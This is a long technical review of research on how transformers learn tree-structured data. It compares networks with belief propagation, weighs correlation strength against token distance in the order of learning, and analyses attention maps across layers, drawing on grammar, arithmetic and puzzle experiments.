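At v = 0.8 this comes to 0.50 nats. It rises to 0.64 at an overconfident v = 0.95 and to 0.69 at an uninformative v = 0.5. In general, the average loss equals the unavoidable uncertainty in the answer plus the divergence of the network's prediction from the exact one. Only the exact probabilities minimise this loss when the data are unlimited, as *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) notes in its analysis of networks trained on problems with computable answers.

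The training sets in these experiments contained only a tiny fraction of the possible sequences, so a typical sequence appeared once, with one label. A network can't find the probability of a masked token by counting how often each symbol followed a given context. It has to pool evidence from many different sequences that share something, such as the same hidden symbol above different tokens. Calibration is therefore informative about what the network has learned, because getting the probabilities right for a new sequence depends on pooling the right training sequences.

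For root classification on unfiltered data, calibration adds little because the leaves determine the root. The exact probabilities are 1 for the true root and 0 for the others, the same as the label. Garnier-Brun and colleagues therefore emphasise the networks they trained on filtered data, where the same leaves can come from different roots and the label is often not the most probable root. These networks, too, gave probabilities close to those of the matching version of belief propagation.

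For masked language modelling, they plotted the network's probabilities against the exact probabilities for 10,000 sequences from the training distribution, and the points lay close to the diagonal. They then repeated the comparison on sequences of tokens drawn uniformly at random.

Random sequences make a meaningful test here because every pair of symbols in this grammar has a parent, so belief propagation can always find a tree and calculate an answer. In a Random Hierarchy Model where only a quarter of the pairs are legal, about one in a billion random 16-token sequences would have a valid tree.

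Drawing the tokens uniformly is equivalent to drawing trees in which each symbol uses its four rules equally often. In the training data, though, the grammar's log-normal weights typically give a symbol's four rules probabilities of around 53%, 26%, 14% and 7%. So the rarest rule appears several times as often in the random sequences as in the training data, and combinations of several rare rules, which hardly ever occur there, become common.

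On these inputs, the network's probabilities still followed the exact ones, but with a wider scatter. We would not expect this agreement on such unusual sequences if the network had learned only what typical sequences look like, so it suggests that the network had learned something close to the rules themselves. The scatter suggests that it had learned them approximately, since belief propagation with the correct rule probabilities would be exact on every input.

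Cagnetta and Acevedo found an even closer match in a larger network that predicts each token from the ones before it. They trained a transformer with five layers of 12 attention maps each, making four passes over 2²⁸ (about 268 million) sequences from the Random Hierarchy Model. At every position, its final loss on new sequences was within 0.007 nats of the minimum calculated by belief propagation. This excess loss equals the average divergence from the exact probabilities, so it measures calibration directly. This result comes from one grammar and one training run.

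### Equal outputs and equal computation

Garnier-Brun and colleagues regard the calibration as evidence of "an equivalence in computation" between their networks and belief propagation. But the comparison shows only which correlations the networks' outputs reflect and when in training they begin to reflect them. It doesn't show what steps the networks use to compute those outputs.

Different procedures can produce the same probabilities, as brute-force addition and belief propagation do. A network of this size can't carry out the brute-force sum explicitly, but there are many other ways to organise the calculation, such as combining the upward and downward passes or doing several levels' work in one layer.

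The researchers trained classifiers with one, two, three and four layers on the full hierarchy. The four-layer network needed the least data, but the three-layer one was nearly as good, and only the one-layer network did clearly badly. Because three layers can identify the root of a four-level tree about as well as four, correct answers don't imply that each layer handles one level. The researchers chose four layers mainly to make the network easier to interpret, and they looked for evidence of the steps in its attention maps and hidden states.

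In their plain-language summary for the ICML conference, Garnier-Brun and colleagues write more cautiously that the models "begin to approximate" belief propagation, which is as much as the outputs can establish. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* makes a similar distinction with the term "functionally Bayesian", which it applies to a model whose predictions have the right amount of uncertainty at every position. It also checks the Kullback-Leibler divergence, because different predictions can be equally uncertain. A network that gives two symbols the probabilities 0.8 and 0.2 is exactly as uncertain as one that gives them 0.2 and 0.8.

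### Other grammars, and smaller training sets

All the main experiments use a single random draw of the rule probabilities. With only four symbols, 16 numbers define the grammar, so one draw can differ noticeably from the next. Garnier-Brun and colleagues show results for three other grammars, but only for root classification. The curves differ in their details, as the researchers expected for such a small vocabulary, but the overall behaviour is the same.

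*Biased Generalization in Diffusion Models* uses this method again, with a grammar of six symbols that have four rules each, so a third of all pairs never occur. An eight-layer transformer receives a sequence in which noise partly obscures every token, and it has to recover the original. Garnier-Brun and colleagues adapted BP_4 to BP_0 to noisy inputs and again measured the network's divergence from each of them during training. They made the comparison at an intermediate noise level because the algorithms hardly differ when the noise is very weak, and rounding each token to the nearest symbol is enough, or very strong, and the input contains almost no information.

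The network again approached the five algorithms in order, from the coarsest to the finest. How far it got depended on the number of training sequences:

| Training sequences | Algorithm that the network came closest to |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | BP_2 |
| 12,000 | BP_1 |
| 70,000 | BP_0 |

These results help separate the effect of more data from that of more training, which the original experiments could not do because they used only one dataset size per task. Each network trained on a fixed set of sequences for tens of thousands of epochs and still learned the levels one after another, so the order does not require new examples throughout training. But a small dataset limited how many levels the network could learn well, however long it trained.

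The researchers also compared networks trained on separate datasets from the same grammar. At first, the networks made nearly the same predictions. After they learned the levels their data could support, their predictions began to diverge, although each network was still getting closer to the exact probabilities. The researchers' explanation is that each network had too little data to determine the next level, so it approximated that level in a way that depended on its own examples. A network between two levels is therefore not simply a mixture of two versions of belief propagation.

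For the same reason, "staircase" is only a loose description. In this later study, the researchers describe the transitions between levels as gradual, especially with adaptive optimisers such as Adam, which they used in both studies. They averaged over 15 networks trained on different datasets, so the order is unlikely to be an accident of one training run, but all 15 datasets came from the same grammar.

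Both studies use sequences of 16 tokens, so there are only four levels to put in order. Both grammars are unambiguous, while sentences in a natural language often have several possible trees. The trees also all have the same shape, a restriction that Parley (2026) points out and removes in *Stagewise and Interpretable Emergence of Inside—Outside Computation in Transformer-based Language Models*. A network trained on trees of one shape can learn once which positions belong together, whereas a reader of English has to work out the grouping for each sentence.

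## Does distance or strength decide what is learned first?

Tokens that are far apart in a tree-generated sequence are usually also weakly correlated, so the stages described above could occur because a transformer learns short-range correlations first or because it learns strong ones first. If strength decides the order, a transformer should learn a strong correlation between distant tokens before a weak one between neighbours.

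Tree data contain a few exceptions, such as neighbouring leaves whose only common ancestor is the root. Garnier-Brun and colleagues averaged their results over all masked positions, which hides these exceptions. To separate distance from strength, we need data in which the experimenter can set each independently.

The architecture gives no obvious reason for distance itself to matter. An attention layer scores every pair of positions with the same matrices, and information takes one step to reach a position, whether it comes from an adjacent position or the far end of the sequence.

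### Choosing which positions matter

Yüksel, Alvarez Lucendo and Flammarion (2026), in *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers*, generate sequences without a tree or hidden symbols. Each new token depends directly on the previous 12, which form three groups of four. The generator represents each token as a vector with a single 1 among 50 entries, one per symbol. It averages the vectors in each group, multiplies the average by a matrix that belongs to the group, and adds up the three results:

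P(next token) = softmax(A_1 x̄_1 + A_2 x̄_2 + A_3 x̄_3),

where x̄_k is the average for group k. The matrices are random rotations multiplied by 28.9, 17 and 10, so group 1 has the most influence on the next token and group 3 the least. The entries of a 50 × 50 rotation matrix have a typical size of 1/√50, or 0.14. A single token in group 1 therefore shifts the score of each candidate by about 28.9 × 0.14 / 4 = 1.0.

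The researchers trained a one-layer transformer with three attention heads, each computing its own attention map. At the start, every head spread its attention evenly. After 60 training steps, all three heads concentrated on group 1. After 300 steps, one head had moved to group 2 while the other two stayed on group 1, and after 1,000 steps each head covered a different group.

To see what the network's predictions depended on, Yüksel and colleagues also trained networks that could see only the last 4, 8 or 12 tokens, which served the same purpose as the versions of belief propagation in the tree experiments. The full network's predictions first approached those of the 4-token network, then the 8-token network and finally the 12-token network. Comparing them with the exact probabilities based on one, two or three groups gave the same order.

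In this set-up, the most important group was also the nearest, so the result fits both explanations. In another experiment, the researchers made the furthest group the most important. The network still learned the groups in order of importance, starting with the tokens 13 and 14 places back and ending with the nearest eight.

Yüksel and colleagues found the stages generally easier to see in the reversed version and concluded that the sequential structure of the task affects learning. Group size could also explain the difference. The groups were equal in size in the original version but not in the reversed one, and a token in a smaller group has more effect on the scores. The table shows the typical effect of one token, assuming that the matrices kept their scales.

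| Importance of the group | Original: places back | Effect of one token | Reversed: places back | Effect of one token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 1 to 4 | 1.0 | 13 to 14 | 2.0 |
| Middle | 5 to 8 | 0.6 | 9 to 12 | 0.6 |
| Lowest | 9 to 12 | 0.35 | 1 to 8 | 0.18 |

The strongest effect is about 3 times the weakest in the original version and more than 11 times the weakest in the reversed one. The clearer stages in the reversed version may therefore come from its larger differences in strength.

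The researchers also varied the differences in strength directly, using a simplified network. When each matrix was 1.5 times as large as the next, the network learned in three distinct stages. At a ratio of 1.3, the stages overlapped. When all three matrices had the same scale, the network learned one group first and then the other two together. Random differences in the initial weights determined which group came first, even though the groups were still at different distances.

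These networks had no built-in preference for nearby tokens, because their position encodings treat each position as a separate label. Some language models use encodings that favour nearby tokens, so distance could have its own effect in those models.

### Why the strongest signal comes first

Yüksel and colleagues explain the order with a simpler problem that they can analyse mathematically. Each group contains one position, the network predicts a vector instead of a symbol, and training uses unlimited data and infinitely small steps. All heads start with even attention over T positions and with value matrices of zero. After a short time t, the attention to position k is approximately

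1/T + t² / (2T³) × (m_k² − the average of m² over all positions),

where m_k is the scale of the matrix for position k, or zero if the position is irrelevant. So attention grows fastest at the position with the largest m_k. The formula doesn't depend on how far back that position is.

Yüksel and colleagues prove that, from such a start, identical heads all converge on the strongest position. Nearly identical heads follow the same path at first, and they stay together longer the more similar they are at the start. Learning then slows down, because a softmax that puts almost all its weight on one position hardly responds to small changes in the scores. Eventually one head moves away. With some further approximations and conditions on the starting point, Yüksel and colleagues prove that this head settles on the second-strongest position, and they extend the argument to later heads. When they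 gave the simplified transformer identical heads, the heads never separated, and the network learned only the first pattern.

In this analysis, the stages appear even with unlimited data, where there is no sampling noise. This supports the earlier suggestion that stages can arise because stronger correlations produce larger gradients. In the experiments, the network also learned in stages when it received new sequences at every step. Smaller datasets did reduce the number of stages, and with 600 sequences the network gave the third group very little attention.

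Zhao and Du (2026), in *Syntax vs. Semantics*, propose a related reason for the delay between stages. They study program code, where a network quickly learns to place punctuation but takes longer to learn to find the earlier line that defines a variable. The gradient that would raise a token's attention score is proportional to the weight the token already receives. If another token's score is higher by 10, this weight is at most e^(−10), or about 0.00005, so the useful token gains almost no attention until the other score falls. This formula depends only on the scores, not on distance, but the patterns learned first in their data are both local and frequent, so the experiments can't separate distance from strength. *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) can't separate them either. It reports that language models learn later, on average, to predict tokens that require a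 longer context.

### Digits that are hard to learn

In arithmetic, the rules of the calculation determine how strongly each input digit correlates with each output digit. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers to add four numbers of up to three digits, as in 349 + 102 + 382 + 907 = 1740. The networks learned the thousands digit of the sum first, then the hundreds, the tens and finally the units, the opposite of the order taught in schools. The researchers then had the networks write the sum backwards, starting with the units. This changed the distance between each output digit and the inputs, but the networks still learned the thousands digit first.

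Correlations explain this order. When a number has a large hundreds digit, the sum tends to have a large thousands digit. But knowing only the 9 in 349 doesn't help predict the last digit of the sum, because the other three numbers add random units digits. Zhao and colleagues prove that no digit of the sum except the first is correlated with any single input digit.

The other digits become predictable only in combination with the carry. If the units are known to add up to between 10 and 19, for example, each of them gives some information about the last digit of the sum. The researchers suggest that a network picks up information about carries while learning the higher digits, which makes the lower ones learnable. To test this, they replaced the thousands digit in the training data with a random number from 0 to 3. Most of the lower digits then stayed close to chance even after hundreds of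 thousands of training steps. The lower digits also stayed at chance when the researchers kept the correct sums but removed the thousands digit from the loss. So a correlation that a network can't detect at the start of training can become useful once the network has learned something else, much as the hidden symbols of a tree strengthen the correlations above them.

Multiplication is harder. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer to multiply two four-digit numbers. It read both numbers and wrote the product starting from the units. The network soon learned the first digit and the last two digits of the product, and later the hundreds digit. It never learned the four digits between the first and the hundreds, and fewer than 1% of its products were entirely correct. A 12-layer network did no better.

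Distance in the sequence can't explain this pattern. The network learned the units digit of the product almost immediately, even though that digit depends on the units digits of both numbers, one of which is the first token in the sequence.

Take 8331 × 5015 = 41,779,965. The last digit requires only 1 × 5. The first digit depends in principle on every input digit, but 8 × 5 = 40 already suggests a 4. The thousands digit of the product, on the other hand, requires four multiplications,

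1 × 5 + 3 × 0 + 3 × 1 + 8 × 5 = 48,

and a carry of 1 from the lower places makes 49, so the digit is 9. Knowing only one or two of the input digits is little help in predicting that 9. Bai and colleagues describe the failure as a problem with long-range dependencies, but the difficulty seems to lie in how many digits the network has to combine, not in how far away they are.

Their remedy supports this reading. They added a second loss term that trained two attention heads in the last layer to predict the running sum (49 in the example) as well as the digit. The same two-layer network then reached 99% accuracy. It again learned the digits at both ends of the product first and worked inwards, learning the hundred-thousands digit last. The distances between tokens were unchanged. But the running sum rises whenever one of the digits in it rises (unless that digit is multiplied by zero), so it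 is correlated with the individual inputs, while its last digit hardly is. This probably gave the network a signal it could learn from at the start of training.

### From broad categories to exact answers

Some networks learn in stages even when all the information comes from the same distance. In *Developmental approach reveals the statistical learning of neural language models*, Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026) invented a language whose sentences contain one word from each of four categories, M, N, P and Q, in that order. P and Q each split into halves and then quarters, and a word from a given quarter of P is always followed by one from the matching quarter of Q.

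The researchers tracked how the network's vectors for the P and Q words formed clusters during training. The two categories had separated by step 24,000, the halves by step 69,000 and the quarters by step 134,000. A P word determines the category, half and quarter of the word directly after it, so distance can't account for the order. The amount of evidence can, because Q follows P in every sentence, but any particular matching pair of quarters appears in only a quarter of the sentences.

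*Understanding the Staged Dynamics of Transformers in Learning Latent Structure* (Saha, Aminmansour and Fyshe, 2025) reports a similar progression in potion puzzles. Each puzzle uses eight of 108 possible stones, arranged like the corners of a cube. A potion turns a stone into a neighbouring one. The network reads a list of examples and must then work out what a stone becomes after two to five potions in a row.

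The model first learned to choose one of the eight stones in the current puzzle. It then narrowed the answer to the three or four stones that a potion sequence of the given length can reach, and finally learned to find the right one. The first stage already uses information from examples spread over the whole input. Longer potion sequences did not delay any stage.

In another version, the researchers left out all examples of one pair of opposite potions and asked the network about one of them. Without these examples, the cube splits into two halves, and the answer is always in the half opposite the starting stone. The network first learned to pick a neighbour of the starting stone, so it found the right stone whenever it chose the right half. It learned which half to choose only afterwards, though we might expect it to learn that first.

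This happened because the network had a shortcut. Each stone carries a reward value, and the values of neighbouring stones follow a fixed pattern. When Saha and colleagues tested the network at different points in training with the starting stone's value hidden, it was consistently more accurate at choosing the half than at choosing the stone. The order of the stages therefore depends on which clues the data contain, and even a rule such as "coarse before fine" allows different orders.

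### Subgrammars learned in parallel

Schulz, Mitropolsky and Poggio (2025) give the main evidence against a fixed order in *Unraveling Syntax* (ICML 2026). They divide a context-free grammar into subgrammars, each consisting of the rules that generate one kind of phrase. They prove that the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the true distribution and a network's predictions is a sum of contributions, one from each subgrammar. When they trained small transformers to predict the next token, all these contributions fell at the same time, so the networks did not finish learning the simple phrases before starting on the more complex ones.

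Schulz and colleagues contrast this with the stages that Cagnetta and Wyart found, and point to two differences. Their own grammars are recursive, so a phrase can contain another phrase of the same kind, and their networks predict every token instead of only the last. The second difference can't be the whole explanation, because Garnier-Brun and colleagues masked tokens at random positions and still observed stages.

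The structure of the data probably matters more. One of the grammars in *Unraveling Syntax* joins three phrases: an arithmetic expression, a string with equal numbers of a's and b's around a c, and a run of x's. The grammar generates each phrase independently and marks its start and end with special tokens, so a network can learn any of the three without knowing anything about the other two. Another grammar nests phrases inside each other over several levels, but each level has its own opening and closing tokens. In the tree models, the network has to infer the hidden symbols from the leaves, and it needs the symbols at one level to make good use of the next.

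The two groups also measure different things. A subgrammar's contribution to the loss combines easy and hard predictions, such as the token right after an opening marker and the one that closes a long phrase, so it can start falling early in training even if the network learns the short-range patterns within each phrase first. The same would happen with a binary tree if we plotted the loss separately for its left and right halves. The two curves would fall together because the halves have the same structure, though each could still fall in steps.

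Schulz and colleagues show that parallel learning is certain if a training step that improves the predictions for one subgrammar never makes those for another worse. They believe that their networks meet this condition but haven't tested it. The condition doesn't hold for every task. Zhao and colleagues trained a transformer to say which of two four-digit numbers is larger, or whether they are equal. As the network learned to recognise equal numbers, it temporarily got worse at comparing numbers that differed only in the thousands digit. Even where the condition holds, a network may still learn some subgrammars faster than others.

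The transformers in *Unraveling Syntax* are small, with one to four layers and vectors of 6 to 32 numbers, compared with 128 in the Bocconi experiments. A lack of layers probably did not prevent learning in stages, since Yüksel and colleagues observed stages in a single layer. Training the same network on both kinds of grammar would show how much vector size matters. Schulz and colleagues leave a theory that unites the two sets of results to future work.

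### When to expect a strict order

In the experiments that separate distance from strength, strength better predicts the order of learning. But we have to measure strength relative to what the network has already learned. At the start of training, the units digit of a sum has no correlation with any single input digit, but it has a useful one once the network has information about the carry.

A network finishes learning a stronger pattern before a weaker one, but the difference in strength alone doesn't prevent it from learning both at the same time. In the experiments above, the network learns one pattern only after another for one of two reasons. All attention heads may first focus on the strongest pattern and need time to separate, as in Yüksel and colleagues' task, or one pattern may be undetectable until the network has learned another, as in the addition task.

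In the Random Hierarchy Model, correlations weaken sharply from one level to the next, and learning each level depends on having learned the one below. Both properties favour learning the levels in a strict order.

The order should break down when patterns are about equally strong, or when they are unrelated and the network has enough capacity to learn them all. Zhao and colleagues saw this in a sorting task where they balanced the training examples so that the leading digit often did not determine which number was larger. After learning to tell three-digit from four-digit numbers, the network learned the comparisons for all four digit places at the same time. If no part of a pattern is useful on its own, as with the middle digits of a product, the network may never learn it.

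A tree grammar could reverse the usual order. Suppose every left child is a copy of its parent and the right children are almost random, except at the top of the tree, where the root's two children strongly depend on each other. In a tree with 16 leaves, leaf 1 would be a copy of the root's left child and leaf 9 a copy of its right child. These leaves would be strongly correlated although they are eight places apart, while leaves 1 and 2 would be nearly independent. If strength decides, a transformer trained on such sequences should learn the top of the tree first.

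## What attention maps show from layer to layer

The accuracy curves described earlier show when a network begins to use each level of the tree, while attention maps show which positions exchange information in each layer. Garnier-Brun and colleagues made attention maps for five networks, one for each filtering level from k = 0 to k = 4, after the networks had finished training on masked language modelling. They averaged each layer's map over 10,000 sequences of the kind the network had trained on, which gives 20 maps because each network has four layers.

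Averaging over sequences keeps only the part of the attention that depends on position. If a layer attended to leaf 3 in half of the sequences and to leaf 4 in the other half, the average would look the same as if it had split its attention evenly between them every time. This should matter little on a fixed tree, because the symbols don't affect which positions belong together.

The prediction uses only the last layer's output at the masked position, so in any one sequence, 15 of the 16 rows of that layer's attention map have no effect on the answer. If the average map for the last layer includes every row of every sequence, it mostly shows attention that had no effect on the predictions.

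### An ideal sequence of maps

Suppose a network has three layers, and each handles exactly one level of a tree with eight leaves. The attention maps would then show each position in every layer attending to the neighbouring subtree that joins its own at the next level up.

| Position | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaf 1 | leaf 2 | leaves 3 and 4 | leaves 5 to 8 |
| Leaf 4 | leaf 3 | leaves 1 and 2 | leaves 5 to 8 |
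| Leaf 6 | leaf 5 | leaves 7 and 8 | leaves 1 to 4 |

Leaf 1 puts all its attention weight on leaf 2 in layer 1, half on each of leaves 3 and 4 in layer 2, and a quarter on each of leaves 5 to 8 in layer 3. Each layer adds its output to the existing vector, so later layers don't need to gather the same information again. The vector at leaf 1 contains information from leaves 1 and 2 after the first layer, leaves 1 to 4 after the second, and all eight after the third.

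On an 8 by 8 grid, the layer 1 map has one filled cell in each row, just left or right of the diagonal. The layer 2 map has four filled 2 by 2 squares, and the layer 3 map has two filled 4 by 4 squares, in the top right and bottom left corners. The diagonal is empty in all three maps.

Garnier-Brun and colleagues show that attention can produce these maps from positions alone. They describe each leaf by its turns on the way down from the root, with +1 for left and −1 for right, so leaf 1 is (+1, +1, +1) and leaf 6 is (−1, +1, −1). To score two leaves, layer 1 multiplies their turns one by one, adds the products for the first two turns and subtracts the product for the last. The score is highest for leaves that took the same path until the last turn and then parted, which is true only of siblings. Layer 2 ignores the last turn, adds the product for the first and subtracts the product for the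 second. Layer 3 uses only the first turn, with a minus sign. Seen from leaf 1, the scores are:

| | Leaf 1 | Leaf 2 | Leaf 3 | Leaf 4 | Leaf 5 | Leaf 6 | Leaf 7 | Leaf 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 1 | 1 | **3** | −1 | 1 | −1 | 1 | −3 | −1 |
| Layer 2 | 0 | 0 | **2** | **2** | −2 | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| Layer 3 | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | **1** | **1** | **1** | **1** |

The construction multiplies the scores by a large constant before the softmax. With a constant of 5, the highest score in each row exceeds the next highest by 10, so every position with a lower score receives less than 0.0001 of the weight.

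*An expressivity analysis of hierarchical modelling in deep transformers via bounded-depth grammars* (2026) uses a similar technique in a proof about what transformers can represent. In each layer of its construction, attention groups children that share a parent, working upwards from the leaves. The construction replaces the softmax with fixed masks and uses a separate attention head for each possible tree shape. If the shape never changes, one head per layer is enough.

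Other patterns would work equally well. After layer 1, the vectors at leaves 3 and 4 both summarise the same pair, so leaf 1 could attend to only one of them in layer 2 and get the same information. It could also spread its weight over all of leaves 1 to 4, because its own vector still holds the summary of leaves 1 and 2 and later weights could subtract that part. A trained network's attention map can therefore look quite different from the ideal one even if the network works up the tree one level per layer.

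### From uniform maps to nested blocks

The attention maps of the trained networks change with the range of the correlations in their data. At k = 4, where only the root links the leaves, the maps are nearly uniform. At k = 3, where the strong correlations are within pairs of siblings, the network concentrates on nearest neighbours. As k falls further, larger blocks appear, up to a size of about 2^(ℓ−k), which is four tokens at k = 2, eight at k = 1 and the whole sequence at k = 0.

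At k = 0 and k = 1, the blocks also clearly grow larger from the early layers to the later ones. The architecture doesn't impose this order, since any layer can attend to any position. The maps have the same overall arrangement as the ideal ones, and Garnier-Brun and colleagues call the two "compatible". They compare them by eye, though, and don't report how much of each layer's attention weight falls on the neighbouring subtree.

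The researchers explain the uniform maps at k = 4 by saying that the network does not need to combine tokens before the final readout. This is correct for root classification, but in masked language modelling the readout receives only the masked position, so evidence from the other leaves must reach that position through attention.

Uniform attention is a good way to collect that evidence. If the leaves are independent given the root, the probability of a root is proportional to a product with one factor per visible leaf. The logarithm of this product is a sum with one term per leaf, and a uniform average over 16 positions gives that sum divided by 16. One layer with a uniform map can compute this average, and the remaining layers may be uniform only because no further computation is needed.

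If every layer handles one level, we can count the layers each dataset requires in the same way. The network needs enough layers to reach the top of each block, plus one more attention layer to combine their results if there are several blocks.

| Filtering level | Tokens per block | Layers within blocks | Layers between blocks | Layers left over |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 4 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| k = 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
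| k = 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| k = 1 | 8 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| k = 0 | 16 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

Garnier-Brun and colleagues count only ℓ − k layers for filtered data. In their scheme, the feed-forward network of the last layer combines the messages from all the blocks. But a feed-forward network works on each position separately, so attention would have to bring the messages together first. At k = 4, their count gives no attention layers, so the network would have to guess the masked leaf without using the other leaves.

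By either count, networks trained on the more heavily filtered data have more layers than they need, and the researchers report that these networks do seem to leave most of their attention layers unused. (The appendix gives the condition as more than k layers, apparently a slip for ℓ − k, because a threshold of k would include the full hierarchy.) They judge this from the appearance of the maps, but removing a layer from a trained network and measuring the change in its predictions would be a more direct test. Spare layers may also explain why the order from small to large is less visible at k = 2 and k = 3, since the network can combine siblings in any of several layers or spread the work across them.

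The table also shows why the maps for k = 0 and k = 1 look alike. The two datasets differ only in whether the root's two children are coordinated, so belief propagation combines the same groups of leaves in the same order for both. In a transformer, attention determines which positions exchange information, while the feed-forward networks can apply the rule probabilities, so a new rule at the top of the tree does not require different attention maps.

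### Filtering as a control

Blocks that widen from layer to layer could have causes other than a tree in the data. These networks encode positions with sine and cosine waves. The dot product of two such codes depends only on the distance between the positions and is largest when that distance is zero, so even a network that had learned nothing about the tree might attend more to nearby tokens.

Attention can also form a tree even when the data have no tree structure. *(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) studies models that read a series of actions and predict the resulting state. In some of these models, successive layers attend to wider windows, which would fit a strategy of combining adjacent actions in pairs, then pairs of pairs. The pattern has redundant and crossing links, and the paper suggests that it consists of several overlapping trees.

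For the Bocconi maps, filtering makes such explanations unlikely. The five networks have the same architecture and position codes and train on the same number of sequences. Their datasets differ only in how far the strong correlations reach. If the position codes produced the blocks, the network for k = 4 should have them too. If later layers attended more widely regardless of the data, the blocks at k = 3 should grow beyond two tokens. The block sizes can also be predicted from the data alone, so the maps could have proved the prediction wrong.

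Leaves 7 and 9 are equally far from leaf 8 in the sequence, but in the tree, leaf 8 is grouped with leaf 7 and its only common ancestor with leaf 9 is the root. Attention that depended only on distance would treat leaves 7 and 9 alike and would appear on the map as a band along the diagonal. A division into blocks reflects their different relationships to leaf 8 in the tree.

The control shows that the correlations in the data shape the maps. Testing whether the networks' predictions depend on the blocks would require changing the attention in a trained network. The researchers publish maps for only one grammar, although they state that their experiments give the same qualitative results on others. The neat order may also depend on the fixed tree. *Do Transformers Parse while Predicting the Masked Word?* (2023) found that, on grammars whose trees vary in shape, attention within a single layer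 covered spans of different lengths.

### Maps from root classification

Garnier-Brun and colleagues also made attention maps for networks that had learned to predict the root with the best possible accuracy. Blocks of about 2^(ℓ−k) tokens appear in these maps too, but the researchers could not identify clearly distinct roles for the layers.

The readout allows this because it receives the vectors from all 16 positions at once. With data filtered at k = 3, for example, the probability of each root is proportional to its prior probability times eight factors, one for each pair of leaves. The network can compute the logarithms of these factors in any layers and at any positions, and the readout can then add them up, so attention never has to connect one pair with another. At k = 4, a feed-forward network with one hidden layer and no attention would be enough.

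With the full hierarchy, inferring the top of the tree requires the two halves of the sequence to interact. But only one position has to collect the information needed to identify the root, and the loss is the same whichever position that is. Attention at the other positions can vary widely as long as that information reaches the one position, so a disorderly set of maps doesn't imply poor inference. Training on masked tokens constrains attention more, because the mask can fall on any leaf and every position must be able to gather evidence from the whole tree.

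### Attention statistics on the Random Hierarchy Model

*Layer Specialization Underlying Compositional Reasoning in Transformers* (Liu, 2025) reduces the attention in each layer to a single score, the variance of the attention across tokens with different places in the tree. The score is low if a layer attends equally to all tokens and high if, say, it attends much more to siblings than to other tokens.

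Liu trained two kinds of transformer on data from the Random Hierarchy Model, with four attention heads per layer. Causal models predict the next token and can attend only to earlier ones. Masked models can attend in both directions, and they learn to predict the root as well as the hidden tokens. Liu tested them on new combinations of familiar rules and on a transfer task, in which the levels with unequal rule frequencies are different from those in training. In the six-layer models, the scores were:

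| Layer | Causal, new combinations | Causal, transfer | Masked, new combinations | Masked, transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| Second | 0.49 | 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.17 | 0.11 to 0.17 |
| Third and fourth | up to 0.08 | up to 0.08 | about 0.08 | about 0.08 |
| Last | low | low | 0.52 | 0.51 |

Liu concludes that causal models do their hierarchical processing in the earliest layers and masked models in the last. But Liu's score measures how uneven the attention is, and it would vary widely between layers even in a network that used them all in perfect order. The scores are therefore compatible with the Bocconi maps, where a masked model uses all its layers in turn.

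In the ideal pattern for 16 leaves, the weight on each attended token is 1 in layer 1, then 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 in the next three layers, because the neighbouring subtree doubles in size each time. Liu gives no formula for the score, but if it is the variance of the average weight per token across the different relationships in the tree, it falls by a factor of four per layer. The first layer would then account for 75% of the total and the last for 1%, even though each layer processes one level of the tree. A high score in the first layer of a causal model is therefore compatible with level-by-level processing. The same calculation predicts a low score in the last layer, but the masked model has a high one there, so it probably organises its attention in some other way.

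The experiments differ in several ways that could matter, including the number of heads, the position codes and the 32 worked examples that most of Liu's models receive with each problem. The scores also don't measure block size, so they can't show whether attention widens with depth.

Liu also tracked the score, averaged over all layers and heads, during training. It rose from about 0.1 to between 0.5 and 0.6 in the first 5,000 steps, while the models were memorising training sequences, and then levelled off. After 15,000 steps, as the models began to solve the harder tests, it fell slightly in the causal model and stayed roughly level in the masked one. These averages must be on a different scale from the scores in the table, which average about 0.2 or less.

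Liu suggests that this specialisation may be necessary for generalisation, but acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and that only interventions could establish a cause. Liu also treats the matching scores of 0.51 as a sign of comparable performance, although they measure attention, not accuracy. The preprint's reference list gives the wrong title and authors for the paper that introduced the Random Hierarchy Model. Overall, the preprint is weak evidence for or against the order in the Bocconi maps.

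### Maps during training

The Bocconi maps all describe networks at the end of training. The maps of the five networks, from k = 4 to k = 0, may not match successive stages of one network learning the full hierarchy, even though the predictions of such a network approach those of BP_4 to BP_0 in the same order. Each of the five networks had all four layers available for its own dataset. The network for k = 3, for example, could combine siblings in any layer and did not need to leave layers free for larger blocks.

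The final maps of a network that learns the full hierarchy are consistent with at least two courses of training. Layer 1 might learn to combine siblings while attention in the other layers stays nearly uniform until each learns its own level. Or all four layers might attend to siblings at first, with the later ones switching to larger blocks as training goes on. Yüksel and colleagues saw something like the second in their task without a tree, where all the attention heads first concentrated on the most important group of tokens and then separated.

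Attention maps from a network partway through training on tree-generated sequences would help decide between them, but published examples are hard to find. Cagnetta et al. and Parley tracked their networks' hidden states during training rather than attention. *Hierarchical Latent Structures in Data Generation Process Unify Mechanistic Phenomena across Scale* (2026) tracked attention on grammar-generated data, but only the kind associated with induction heads, which attend to the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token. This attention rose sharply at about 6,000 training steps, about 2,000 steps after the model learned which tokens the syntax allows.

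*Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers* (2024) trained a 24-layer network with one head per layer to follow a chain of references through its input. The study identified which attention links the finished network used, then searched checkpoints saved every 80 steps to find when the average weight on each link first exceeded 0.5. One could apply the same method to tree data by tracking the total weight that each position gives to its neighbouring subtree in each layer.

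## What hidden states contain at each layer and training stage

Attention maps show which positions exchange information, but not what that information is. To find out, researchers examine the hidden states, the network's vectors at each position after each layer. On tree-generated data they know every hidden symbol behind every sequence, so they can check, for example, whether the vector at leaf 6 identifies that leaf's grandparent. The experiments below all use trees of fixed shape.

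### Ancestors in a masked-token model

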